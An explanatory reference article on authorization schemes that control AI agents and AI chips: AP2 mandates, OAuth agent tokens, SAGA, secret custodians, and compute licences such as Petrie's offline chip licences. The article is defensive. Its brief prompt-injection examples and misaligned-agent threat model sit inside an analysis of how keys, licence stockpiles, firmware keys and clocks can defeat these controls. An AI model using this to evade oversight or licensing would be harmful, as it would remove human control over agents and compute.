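# Single points of failure in centralized authorization for AI agents

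## What it means for an AI agent to need outside permission

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It calls other software, moves files, sends messages and buys things, choosing its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Some agents need outside permission to act. Before such an agent spends money, starts up on a new machine or copies itself, another party must approve, and software or hardware outside the agent's control must block the action unless there is proof of approval. Companies already use such controls for payments and access to internal systems, and some researchers want to extend the idea to chips that stop computing when a licence expires.

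The authority is the party whose decision or signature permits the action. It issues a permission, which may be a credential (data that proves who an agent is or what it may do), a licence (permission to run, or to use a set amount of computing, for a limited time or quantity) or an approval (permission for one stated action). The enforcer is the service, gateway or chip that checks the permission and blocks the action if there isn't one.

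Computer security has long separated deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards for online services, describes the usual pattern. A "policy decision point" rules on each request, and a "policy enforcement point", such as a gateway in front of a database, intercepts the request and applies the ruling. A company can then change its rules in one place without changing every application, but a fault there can affect every application at once.

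### One purchase from request to effect

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is one example. Google announced it in September 2025, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are now turning it into a standard. Suppose a user wants one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from a particular shop but does not want to wait at the screen until they go on sale. AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes a sample permission for almost the same purchase.

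The agent begins by drafting the permission, which AP2 terms a "mandate". The draft lists the item, a quantity of one, the shop, an expiry time and a public key belonging to the agent. A companion mandate covers payment and can set a budget. The agent passes both to a "trusted surface", a confirmation screen that runs on ordinary deterministic code with no language model in it, and there the user reads the terms and accepts them. That is the decision. The company that provides the agent then signs the mandates with its signing key, a secret number that it must keep where the agent can neither read it nor use it without going through the screen. (AP2 also lets the user sign with a credential from an outside issuer. Where the agent's provider signs, the provider is the authority.)

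When the sneakers go on sale, the agent assembles an order, and the shop returns a signed statement of what the order contains. The agent then writes a final pair of mandates for this order alone and signs them with its own key. Its signature has authority only because the mandates the user accepted name the agent's key and set the limits within which it may sign.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* then divides the checks among several enforcers. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, releases a payment credential only after comparing the payment mandate with the user's limits. The shop verifies the signatures, confirms that the order is the one it quoted, and checks the item, quantity and seller against the user's terms. This last check fails if the shop's software does not recognize a limit. The payment processor confirms that the payment credential fits this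 order. After the money moves, the agent and the credential provider receive signed receipts. The credential provider thus both enforces the user's mandate and issues a permission of its own.

### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a document and a secret, called the private key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signer can share the public key because it isn't feasible to work out the private key from it. The check fails if someone alters even one character of the document or signs it with a different key.

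An enforcer can therefore check a permission without holding any secret or contacting the authority, which makes signatures convenient for a scheme with many agents and shops. But a valid signature proves only that someone applied the private key to this exact text, not that the rightful owner did so or had a good reason. If someone steals the private key and forges a permission, an enforcer cannot tell it from a genuine one by the signature.

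The enforcer also has to know whose public key it is using. It can learn this from a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given name, such as a website's. The organization that signs certificates is called a certificate authority. When a browser opens a bank's site, the site sends its certificate, and the browser checks the certificate authority's signature before trusting the bank's key. To check that signature, the browser needs the authority's own public key, which another certificate may confirm. The chain ends at a root, a key the browser trusts simply because it came with the browser or the operating system. Anyone who controls a signing key high in the chain can produce acceptable certificates for names below it, as intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar did in 2011.

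Permissions and certificates end by expiry or revocation. Each has a validity period, the time from issue to expiry, which an enforcer can apply with only a correct clock. Revocation cancels a permission, or trust in a key, before expiry. It is harder to enforce because the enforcer has to learn of it. An enforcer that cannot find out whether a permission or key has been revoked must either refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Web browsers limit their revocation checks and generally fail open when a check cannot be completed.

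Agents make revocation even harder. An agent may hand part of its permission to sub-agents, using tokens that it can narrow and pass on without going back to the issuer, and South describes the problem of cancelling such a chain promptly as largely unsolved. South suggests limiting a permission by number of operations as well as by time, because a fast agent can do a lot before even a short time limit expires. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, also point out that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted or recall information that a recipient already has.

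### Why the decision sits outside the agent

A conventional program follows steps set by its programmers, but an agent may carry out the same instruction in different ways. For this reason, AP2 is based on the premise that even a well-behaved agent needs tighter limits than a human user.

An agent may make a mistake, such as ordering the wrong thing. It may also be manipulated. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to send a report to Alice and opens a document containing a request to copy in Bob. The language model receives both the directory entry with Alice's address and the request about Bob as text, and nothing in that text establishes which source has the authority to change who receives the report. Finally, an agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends that neither its developer nor its user intended, and it might then deliberately seek extra power. In each case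 the agent's judgement has failed, so a limit that the agent could lift on its own judgement would give no protection. AP2's threat model accordingly treats the agent as a potential attacker, and AP2 requires every validation to happen in deterministic code.

Outside permission bounds the damage without making the agent any wiser. A manipulated agent with leave to spend $100 can still waste the $100.

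One reason to centralize the authority is that a single refusal can then stop many agents, or every activity of one agent. South recommends that companies respond to a suspected compromise by deleting the agent's identity at the central identity provider, which invalidates all the associated credentials and notifies the connected systems. Without a central provider, staff would have to find each credential separately, along with whatever the agent had passed to its sub-agents.

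Another reason for a central authority is to count purchases across agents. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it, with the check and the reservation made in one indivisible step. AP2 has a related gap. It forbids an agent to present a second open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the previous one, but the agent is responsible for following that rule, and a shop that sees only its own orders cannot tell whether it has. A party that sees all the payments could. Central authorities are useful and dangerous for much the same reason, which is that everything depends on one record or one decision.

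The authority that grants permission can be software. In practice, people set limits in advance, the software applies them, and only unusual requests go to a person. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which could trigger hundreds of separate operations within seconds. Anyone asked to approve them all would soon be approving them without reading. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard launched a virtual card for agents in September 2026 that works in a similar way. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict retailers or insist on approving each purchase. In a survey of US and British consumers who buy fashion items, commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under preset conditions.

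### Single points of failure and the two directions of error

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone defeats the scheme. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, an entry in a data-storage industry dictionary, defines it more narrowly as a component or path whose failure would make the system inoperable. That definition suits a disk array but fits an authorization scheme poorly, because an authorization scheme can be defeated while remaining fully operable. If a thief has the signing key, every enforcer still checks every permission, but every forged permission passes and the monitoring screens show a healthy service. Spare servers do not help with this. Keeping a copy of the signing key on each of three machines protects against the loss of one machine, but it also means the thief can steal the key from any of the three.

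CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, comes closer because it covers compromised components as well as ones that stop working. Its main case is Change Healthcare, the largest processor of medical claims in the United States. In February 2024, attackers got in through a remote access server that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attack stopped claims processing across the country and compromised the health information of over 100 million people. Hospitals reported losing more than $1 million a day.

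Those two kinds of harm correspond to two errors an authorization scheme can make, letting through a forbidden action and blocking a permitted one. Let P be the set of actions the rules permit and A the set the enforcers let through. Actions in A but not in P are forbidden ones that got through, and actions in P but not in A are legitimate ones that were blocked. The security condition that Zhou and Zhang propose amounts, in simplified form, to A ⊆ P, meaning that the rules must permit every action that gets through. A scheme that refuses everything satisfies this condition, since A is then empty, but is useless. An auditor therefore has to check for both errors, and the acceptable balance between them will differ from action to action. Delaying a pair of sneakers does almost no harm, whereas blocking an urgent order for hospital supplies could do more harm than a good deal of overspending.

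An agent can carry out a forbidden action even when no component has broken. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, the user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a credential that in effect says only "may send mail". The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and delivers to Bob.

The authority itself can fail in four ways:

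- Compromise: an outsider steals the signing key, or takes over the system that uses it, and issues permissions at will.
- Outage: a crash, a network fault or an attack leaves the authority unable to answer, so that existing permissions run out and no new ones arrive.
- Insider abuse: someone who works for the authority uses legitimate access to permit what the rules forbid or to refuse what they allow.
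- Capture: an outside interest, such as a government or a company, gains control of the authority's decisions.

Compromise mostly lets forbidden actions through. An outage blocks permitted actions if the enforcers fail closed and can let forbidden ones through if they fail open. Insider abuse and capture can cause either error. They are hard to handle for a designer who thinks mainly about theft, because the key stays where it belongs and every signature is authentic.

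### An example authority

The figures below estimate the size of these failures for a hypothetical authority that serves 100,000 agents. Its permissions last 60 minutes, each agent renews after 30 minutes, and each agent can spend at most $100 per hour. The estimates assume that renewals are spread evenly over time and that the enforcers keep one shared tally of each agent's spending over any 60-minute period.

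| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100,000 | chosen |
| Validity period | 60 minutes | chosen |
| Renewal | after 30 minutes | chosen |
| Spending cap | $100 per agent per hour | chosen |
| Renewals to sign | about 56 per second | 100,000 ÷ 1,800 seconds |
| Time left on a permission | 30 to 60 minutes, 45 on average | renewal at half-life |
| Most that all agents can spend | $10 million per hour | 100,000 × $100 |

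The timings are realistic, but the $100 cap is arbitrary. SPIRE, an open-source system that issues short-lived credentials to software, makes its standard certificates valid for one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. By default, they are renewed halfway through that lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, where "agent" means a local helper program, not an AI agent. The sneaker mandate in AP2 also expires one hour after issue. The load is modest, since a SPIRE server by default accepts up to 500 signing requests per second from a single network address.

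With these settings, an outage shorter than 30 minutes does not stop any agent that already holds a permission. But if the authority can stop a rogue agent only by declining to renew its permission, the agent may keep running for up to 60 minutes and spend up to $100. Cutting the validity period to 10 minutes, with renewal after 5, would limit the rogue agent to 10 minutes. It would also raise the authority's load to about 333 signatures per second, and an outage would begin to halt legitimate work after 5 minutes.

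The $10 million ceiling holds only while the permissions are genuine. Someone who stole the signing key could sign permissions for nonexistent agents, with any cap, and the ceiling would then depend on whatever limits the enforcers maintain independently.

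## Tracing who can permit an agent's action

An audit of an authorization scheme begins with a list. For each action that could do serious harm, the auditor writes down every party that could cause the enforcers to allow it against the rules, or to block it when the rules permit it. The authority itself is only the first entry. To find the others, the auditor starts from the effect, such as money leaving an account, and works backwards:

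1. Find the last enforcer that could stop the action.
2. List everything its answer depends on: the permission, the public key that verifies it, the rules, the time, any stored record such as a spending tally, and the enforcer's own software.
3. For each of these, name whoever can create, change or withhold it.
4. Ask the same questions about each party named, stopping only at parties the operator has knowingly decided to trust.
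5. Record whether each party could allow the action, block it or both, and whether it could do so alone.

One task may need several such lists. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from company records. Permission to read the records does not include permission to send them to an outside service for processing, or to pass the draft to another agent for review. Each of those steps has its own enforcer and its own set of parties who can permit it.

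### OAuth tokens with separate fields for user and agent

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues an access token. The app presents the token to the resource server, which holds the calendar. In this report, the authorization server is the authority and the resource server is the enforcer. When an agent uses such a token, the service often cannot distinguish the agent from the user. South wants to replace this practice with explicit delegation.

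*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes adding the agent to the OAuth authorization process. Suppose an agent needs to write to a user's calendar. The application it works through tries the request, and the resource server refuses it. The application then sends the user's browser to the authorization server with the agent's identifier. If the user agrees, the authorization server issues a single-use code tied to the user, the application and the agent. The application returns the code with a token that proves the agent's identity. The authorization server issues the access token only after checking that this is the agent the user accepted.

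The draft's sample token has separate fields for the user ("user-456"), the application and the agent ("actor-finance-v1"). It permits reading email and writing to the calendar, and it expires an hour after it is issued. The resource server validates the token and can use the three fields to record who acted for whom.

But only the authorization server signs the token. The user's click produces no signature for the resource server to check, and the draft even makes the consent screen optional. A malicious authorization server could therefore issue a token for any user, any agent and any access the resource server offers, and the fields would record a delegation that never took place. It could also refuse to issue tokens.

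### Adding the user's own signature

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) adds a signature from the user. The scheme uses three tokens. A login service, called an OpenID Provider, signs an ID token with information about the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent, which the user has registered with the same login service. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two (for example, by including their hashes) and sets the agent's limits and an expiry time. A service checks that all three tokens are valid and belong together before it grants access.

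A dishonest login service can no longer write the delegation by itself, as long as services know the user's real public key. In South and colleagues' design, services verify the tokens through the login service. If they also get the user's public key there, the login service could present its own key as the user's and sign delegations with it. An independent source for users' keys would prevent this, and some decentralized identity schemes aim to provide one. The login service could still block any agent by declining to validate its tokens. The company that supplies the agent may also belong on the list, since South and colleagues suggest that it could register new agents automatically in the background.

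### SAGA's central Provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) governs contact between agents, such as when Bob's calendar agent tries to arrange a meeting with Alice's. It puts a central registry, the Provider, in charge of introductions.

Alice first obtains a certificate for her public key from an outside certificate authority. She registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that she is human. She then signs her agent's network address and keys, and a batch of one-time keys that other agents will need to contact hers. She also sets a contact policy, which might allot ten one-time keys to any calendar agent at a particular company. The Provider checks her signatures, stores everything and signs the registration.

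When Bob's agent asks to contact Alice's, the Provider checks the policy and the number of keys Bob's agent has left, and hands over one key. Bob's agent verifies Alice's signatures. Alice's agent verifies the Provider's signature on Bob's registration, then issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The two agents then communicate directly, and Bob's agent returns to the Provider only when the token runs out. In tests with the agents and the Provider on three continents, this process added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between half a minute and six minutes.

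Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack by rogue agents, but they assumed that the Provider follows the protocol. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru dropped that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026). They found that a dishonest Provider could admit users without confirming that they are human, hand out one-time keys in violation of the contact policy, turn away legitimate agents and copy users' login details. It could also accept Alice's request to revoke an agent, report success and do nothing. Some of the damage would remain even after an honest Provider took over. SAGA allows one account per person, so a corrupted registration could still keep someone out.

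Alice's signature on the one-time keys should stop the Provider from inventing keys for her agent, but only if the certificate authority is a separate party. In the version Syros and colleagues built, the certificate authority ran inside the Provider, so anyone who controlled the Provider could certify a false public key for Alice and sign one-time keys with it. An auditor should therefore list the parties in the deployed system and count any two that share an owner or a server as one.

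Laws and colleagues compared several remedies. Running the Provider as a group of replicas that must agree on every answer blocks all the attacks except copying private data, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are dishonest. However, this cut throughput to roughly 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. Checking the Provider's logs against its database kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput, and sending the Provider test requests from apparently ordinary users kept about 85%.

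The test requests work by sampling. If the Provider cheats on a fraction α of requests, each check notices cheating with probability q, and the auditor makes m checks every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

With four perfect checks every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats on 1% of requests would go undetected for a little over six minutes on average. The formula assumes the Provider treats test users like everyone else. If it cheats only Alice, α is zero for the test users, who will never catch it. Log checking covers Alice's requests too, but the cloud operator who does it can read the decrypted traffic, including passphrases, and so becomes another party on the list.

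### Custodians that hold secrets for the agent

Many services accept only a password or an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller. If the agent holds the key, a malicious web page may trick the agent into revealing it. A separate program, called a custodian, can instead keep the key and use it on the agent's behalf.

In the protocol that Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose, the agent describes the operation it wants: which secret to use, on what request, until when and how many times. The custodian adds a fresh random number, r. The user's device displays the operation, o, and if the user approves, the device signs

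β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where H is a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint, and ‖ means joining texts end to end. Any change to the operation changes β and invalidates the signature. The device also derives a key that unlocks the custodian's encrypted store and sends it with the signature. The custodian checks that r is unused, that the approval has not expired and that the signature matches. It then unlocks the store, carries out the operation and returns only the result to the agent. In a test with a simulated user device, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds per call, not counting the time a person needs to decide.

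This protects well against a manipulated agent and against a thief who copies the custodian's disk, because the store stays locked without the user's device. It protects much less well against the custodian itself, which has to decrypt the store to carry out even one approved operation. The service at the other end still accepts the bare API key and never receives the user's signature, so a dishonest custodian could copy the secrets the first time the user approves anything and use them until someone replaces them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not protect secrets in the custodian's memory and suggest running it in isolated hardware.

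The user's device also has to show the operation accurately and send the unlocking key to the custodian. If the device and the custodian have no direct connection, the device needs the custodian's genuine public key. Otherwise, someone who substituted their own public key could read the unlocking key in transit.

### Signed mandates and approval of single actions

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design that lets the service see the human's signature. Ganesan has not yet fully built it. The design relies on passkeys, which are login keys that people keep on a phone or laptop and unlock with a fingerprint or PIN. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that identifies the agent's key, lists the services the agent may use and the actions it may take, and sets an expiry. The mandate also lists actions that need approval each time, such as publishing a software package.

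The authenticator, a separate program on the agent's machine, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware where available. For a routine action, it checks the mandate and signs the request. For an action on the approval list, it first sends a summary to the person's phone, and the passkey signs a hash of that one action. The software that runs the agent fills in the service's address from the live connection. Because the language model cannot choose the address, an agent lured to a look-alike site cannot produce a signature that the real site would accept.

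The service enforces authorization. It first confirms that it has an unrevoked key for the agent and that the request carries the service's own address and a fresh challenge. It then verifies the signature and checks that a counter has risen since the last request, because one that hasn't suggests a copied key. Next, it checks the mandate, the strength of the hardware protection and, where required, the human approval. If everything passes, it issues a short-lived token.

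An administrator of the agent's machine could defeat the authenticator's software checks and get signatures for routine actions within the mandate. Publishing a package would still require the passkey on the phone. But an ordinary passkey signs a hash that a person can't read. Unless the phone itself recomputes the hash from the action on its screen, whoever controls the authenticator could display one action and get a signature for another.

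Ganesan excludes such administrators from the threat model, along with a compromised identity provider (the service that manages a company's logins). The identity provider has real power in this design because revocation there destroys the agent's keys, and a service may also leave the policy checks to it. The makers of the secure hardware also belong on the list, since services rely on their statements about how well a key is protected.

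### Authorities that the diagram leaves out

Account recovery can override most of these designs, though none of them shows it as an authority. SAGA's users log in with an email address and a passphrase. If the Provider resets passphrases by email, the email company can take over an account, and so can anyone who persuades its support staff to give them access to the user's email. A help desk that can enrol a replacement for a lost passkey creates the same risk. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the passkey itself unlocks the secrets, so a help desk can't replace it. But a user who deletes the only enrolled passkey loses the stored secrets, which blocks legitimate permissions rather than allowing false ones.

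Many enforcers fetch the authority's public key from a list the authority publishes on the web, so that the authority can change keys without updating every enforcer. Anyone who can edit the list can add their own key and sign permissions with it, without access to the real signing key. They could also delete the real key, which would make enforcers reject genuine permissions once they refresh their copies of the list.

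Enforcers find the list through the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. Whoever controls the authority's domain records can send enforcers to a different server. That person can usually also get a valid certificate for the domain, because certificate authorities commonly accept control of a domain as proof of the right to it. The company that registers the domain and the one that hosts its records are therefore both among those who can permit an agent's action.

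Enforcers need accurate clocks to tell whether a token has expired. The sample OAuth token lasts 3,600 seconds. An enforcer whose clock is two hours behind would accept it for two extra hours, and one whose clock is more than an hour ahead would reject every new token. If all the enforcers get their time from one source, an incorrect time from that source can cause either error at all of them at once.

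Policy administrators can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one while every signature remains genuine. The change may be hard to spot. In SAGA, the most specific rule that matches an agent overrides the others. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a company's agents in general may have 25 one-time keys, its calendar agents 10, and Alice's calendar agent 15. An auditor who read only the general rule would get Alice's limit wrong, so it is safer to compute the result for particular agents and compare it with what the owner intended.

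Finally, whoever signs updates for the enforcer's software can remove the check altogether. So can whoever signs updates for the software that displays terms to the user, or for the operating system beneath both.

### One purchase, fully traced

The earlier gold sneakers example shows what a finished list looks like. The user accepted terms on a confirmation screen, and the agent's provider signed them. The credential provider checked the payment against the budget, and the shop checked the order's item, quantity and seller against the terms. The payment processor then matched the payment to the order. The table assumes that the shop and the credential provider get the agent provider's public key from the same published list.

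| Party | How it could allow a forbidden purchase | How it could block a permitted one | What it could get through alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | accept terms without reading them | decline the terms | anything the user can afford |
| Agent's provider | sign terms the user never saw | refuse to sign | any item, any budget |
| Whoever can reset the user's account at the provider | log in and accept new terms | lock the user out | any item, any budget |
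| Supplier of the confirmation screen's software | show one set of terms and submit another | break the screen | any item, any budget |
| Whoever controls the key list or its domain name | add a false key | remove the real key | any item, any budget |
| Credential provider | ignore the budget | withhold payment | the right shoes at too high a price |
| Shop | ignore the terms for the item | refuse the order | the wrong goods, within budget |
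| Payment processor | use the payment for another order | decline the payment | misuse of a payment already released |
| Shared time source | set clocks slow | set clocks fast | the original purchase, after expiry |
| Policy administrator or software supplier of one enforcer | switch off its check | make its check reject everything | whatever that enforcer alone would catch |
| Agent | exploit a check that fails | never place the order | nothing outside the terms if the checks work |

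The last column separates the single points of failure from parties that can defeat only one check. Suppose someone wants the wrong shoes at a price above the budget. Let F mean that a false set of terms carries an acceptable signature, S that the shop skips its check, and C that the credential provider skips its own. If the payment processor does nothing more than match the payment to the order, the purchase succeeds when

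F or (S and C).

The shop and the credential provider both compare the order with the same signed terms, so they are not two independent layers of protection. Five rows of the table, starting with a careless user, can make F true. Adding a third enforcer that reads the same terms would not remove any of them.

If the user instead signed the terms with an outside issuer's credential, the agent's provider could forge the user's acceptance only if it also controlled the confirmation screen or the issuer. But the issuer, the maker of the user's device and whoever can replace a lost credential would have to be added to the table of parties to examine. The change may still be worthwhile if these parties are harder to corrupt than the agent's provider.

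### How far standards had got by late 2026

By late 2026, standards handled a single delegation reasonably well, but not a chain of delegations. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the main candidates in April in *AI Identity*. They judged that OAuth works when one user delegates to one agent, but found no deployed standard for verifying delegation across several agents. They rated only the WIMSE and SPIFFE family, which includes SPIRE's short-lived credentials, as ready for production. Those credentials prove which program is calling, but not what it is allowed to do.

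Suppose Alice asks a travel agent to book a flight, the travel agent hands the booking to a second agent, and that agent hands the payment to a third. The airline needs to know that Alice started the chain and that no step widened what she allowed. If each step goes through a different authorization server, each server is another party that could widen her permission. In Ganesan's design, which has not been implemented, every new mandate must be a subset of its parent in services, actions and duration, and must not lower the required hardware protection.

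Most of the standards work was still in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The *OAuth 2.0 Extension* draft, which had a separate agent field, expired in February 2026. In April, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a common way to represent the acting party, because existing token formats represent it inconsistently. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed combining several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and delegation over several steps.

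*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) went further. Its framework applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. The framework's successor, AIMS, was an individual submission with unfinished security sections when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April. By November, Ganesan could cite it as an IETF working group document, meaning the group had taken it on but not necessarily finished it. One other draft lets a company's identity provider decide which applications an agent may reach, and Ganesan reports that identity providers for businesses have already adopted it.

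Everyday practice was further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface. About 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. When agents share a static key, the list of those who could permit an action has to include everyone who has ever had a copy, and the service's logs may not show which of them used it.

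## Licensing the running and copying of agents

The schemes described so far check an agent's individual actions, such as a login, payment or message. An agent can escape them by finding an unguarded route to the same result. Some researchers would instead require a licence from a central authority before an agent can use the computer it needs to run, and permission again before it copies itself. The authority could then stop many agents by issuing no more licences, but a long enough outage at the authority would also stop them.

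### Chips that stop when the supply of keys stops

A 2022 proposal called crypto-fed computation would put this control inside the processor. The chips that run large AI models would contain a lock that slowed or stopped them unless an outside controller kept sending new cryptographic keys.

In one version, the chip sends a signed request to do a certain number of further computations, and the controller decides whether to sign a reply. In another, each chip has a digital wallet and destroys tokens from it as it works. Anyone can watch its consumption on a public ledger, and the controller keeps it running by topping up the wallet. The chip must verify that the tokens have been destroyed, because an owner who could intercept the message and fake the confirmation could keep computing without using up tokens. The weakness of the request-and-reply version is that a chip could request more computations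 than it needs and save the surplus.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed hardware that runs a program only with a mathematical proof that the program meets a formal specification. Such proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. The hardware could also require a cryptographic signature before a device acts. If it required a new signature every hour, the signature would work as a licence, and every device under the rule would stop within an hour of the signer's last signature.

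With a proof, no authority has to approve each program, but someone still has to write the specification, and anyone who can change it belongs on the auditor's list. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that programs that passed such a test would generally not be neural networks, which would exclude today's agents. They considered the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily.

### Petrie's offline licence

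*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a much simpler design that existing chips might support after an update to their firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. The design is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the authority. The chip's owner can apply for licences by email and load them as small files.

Each licence contains a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip and an ID number of its own, all signed by the authority, which in Petrie's design is a government regulator. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose this measure because every AI chip can count cycles and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off, without distinguishing one kind of work from another. The chip itself is the enforcer:

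1. When it starts up, or when its allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
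4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The chip ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising licence number prevents reuse on the same chip. The protected memory stops the owner from restoring an earlier record, which would let them use the same licence repeatedly.

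A chip loses the unused part of its licence when it loses power. After a power cut at a data centre, every chip would need a new licence to restart, so even an honest operator has good reason to keep spare licences.

The owner also physically possesses the enforcer, which is unusual among the schemes in this reference. Someone who tampers with a chip's wiring might slow its meter or disable the part that halts it. Petrie suggests taking several readings and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, but a faulty sensor could then also stop legitimate work. Petrie accepts that a firmware-only design can't stop every physical attack and concentrates on those cheap enough to repeat across thousands of chips.

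### How stored licences delay a shutdown

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

If the authority stops issuing licences, a busy chip can keep running until it has used up the ones it holds. Each stored licence adds 6.8 days, so a chip with ten in reserve and one just started could run for about 75 days. Licences have no expiry date, so an owner can also keep one for years and use it when the authority least wants the chip to run. The example authority's one-hour permissions would stop an agent far sooner, but agents could keep working for only 30 to 60 minutes during an outage, while a chip with one spare licence could run through an outage of nearly a week.

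Smaller licences would shorten the delay, but the chip has to record which ones it has used. Petrie's more secure option stores this record in fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. The table assumes 100 spare bits, one bit for each licence, and continuous use at 1.7 GHz.

| Clock cycles per licence | Running time per licence | Delay from five stored licences | Total running time from 100 licences |
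|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 16 hours | 3.4 days | 68 days |
| 10^15 | 6.8 days | 34 days | 1.9 years |
| 3 × 10^15 | 20 days | 102 days | 5.6 years |

To last five years, a chip with so little memory needs licences that run for almost three weeks each, and every spare licence then delays a shutdown by almost three weeks.

To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own state with a key unique to that chip. The regulator would issue more licences only after seeing that the chip had used the earlier ones. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a version in which the chip generates a request containing a random number and waits for the regulator to sign it. If the chip kept only one request open at a time, its owner could not collect replies in advance, but every restart would then depend on reaching the regulator.

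### Leaked regulator keys and leaked firmware keys

Someone who steals the regulator's signing key can write valid licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from a set fraction of them such as two-thirds, which is the idea behind threshold signing.

Recovery from such a theft would be slow. Each chip stores the regulator's public key in its firmware, so replacing that key means updating every chip. An owner running on forged licences has no reason to install the update. Petrie would pressure owners through their warranties and their eligibility to buy more chips, and would use attestation to confirm that they had installed the update.

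A thief could also use the regulator's key to block legitimate work. The chip rejects any licence number that isn't higher than the last one it used. If the thief loaded a forged licence with an enormous number, the chip would then reject all the regulator's genuine licences as old. Petrie's checks set no limit on how far the number may jump, and a designer should add one.

The manufacturer's firmware key is more dangerous still. Whoever has it can sign firmware that contains a different regulator's public key or no licence check at all. Petrie points out that an attacker need not steal the key if an employee of the manufacturer can insert a back door. Chips can refuse to load firmware older than a stored minimum version, but that does nothing against malicious firmware with a newer version number. Unlicensed computing becomes possible if

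(enough regulators' keys leak) or (the firmware key leaks).

Adding regulators strengthens only the first half. Petrie would keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions because of their conflict of interest, yet the manufacturer's key can override every regulator. That key needs at least as much protection as the regulators' keys, including a requirement for more than one signer.

### From proposal to working chips

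O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They describe a wider range of quantities to meter, including energy use, arithmetic operations and data sent between chips. Metering several quantities makes tampering harder and helps the system stay useful if the resources that matter for AI change. A chip without a licence could also run at reduced capacity instead of halting, which would make an outage at the authority less damaging.

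Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, is a commercial precedent for licensing AI chips. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that check licences. It provides less evidence about security, because a customer avoiding a fee is a much weaker opponent than a government that wants to train a military AI system, and O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms that could resist attackers up to that level. They described research on licensing AI chips as at an early stage. Their open questions included how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, how large each licence should be and who should issue them.

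Manufacturers keep selling chips without any such control, so the longer it is delayed, the more chips will lack it. For this reason O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that can be added to chips already in use. Petrie had estimated that a robust firmware version would take six months to develop, and that a more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years.

### Registering a copy before it acts

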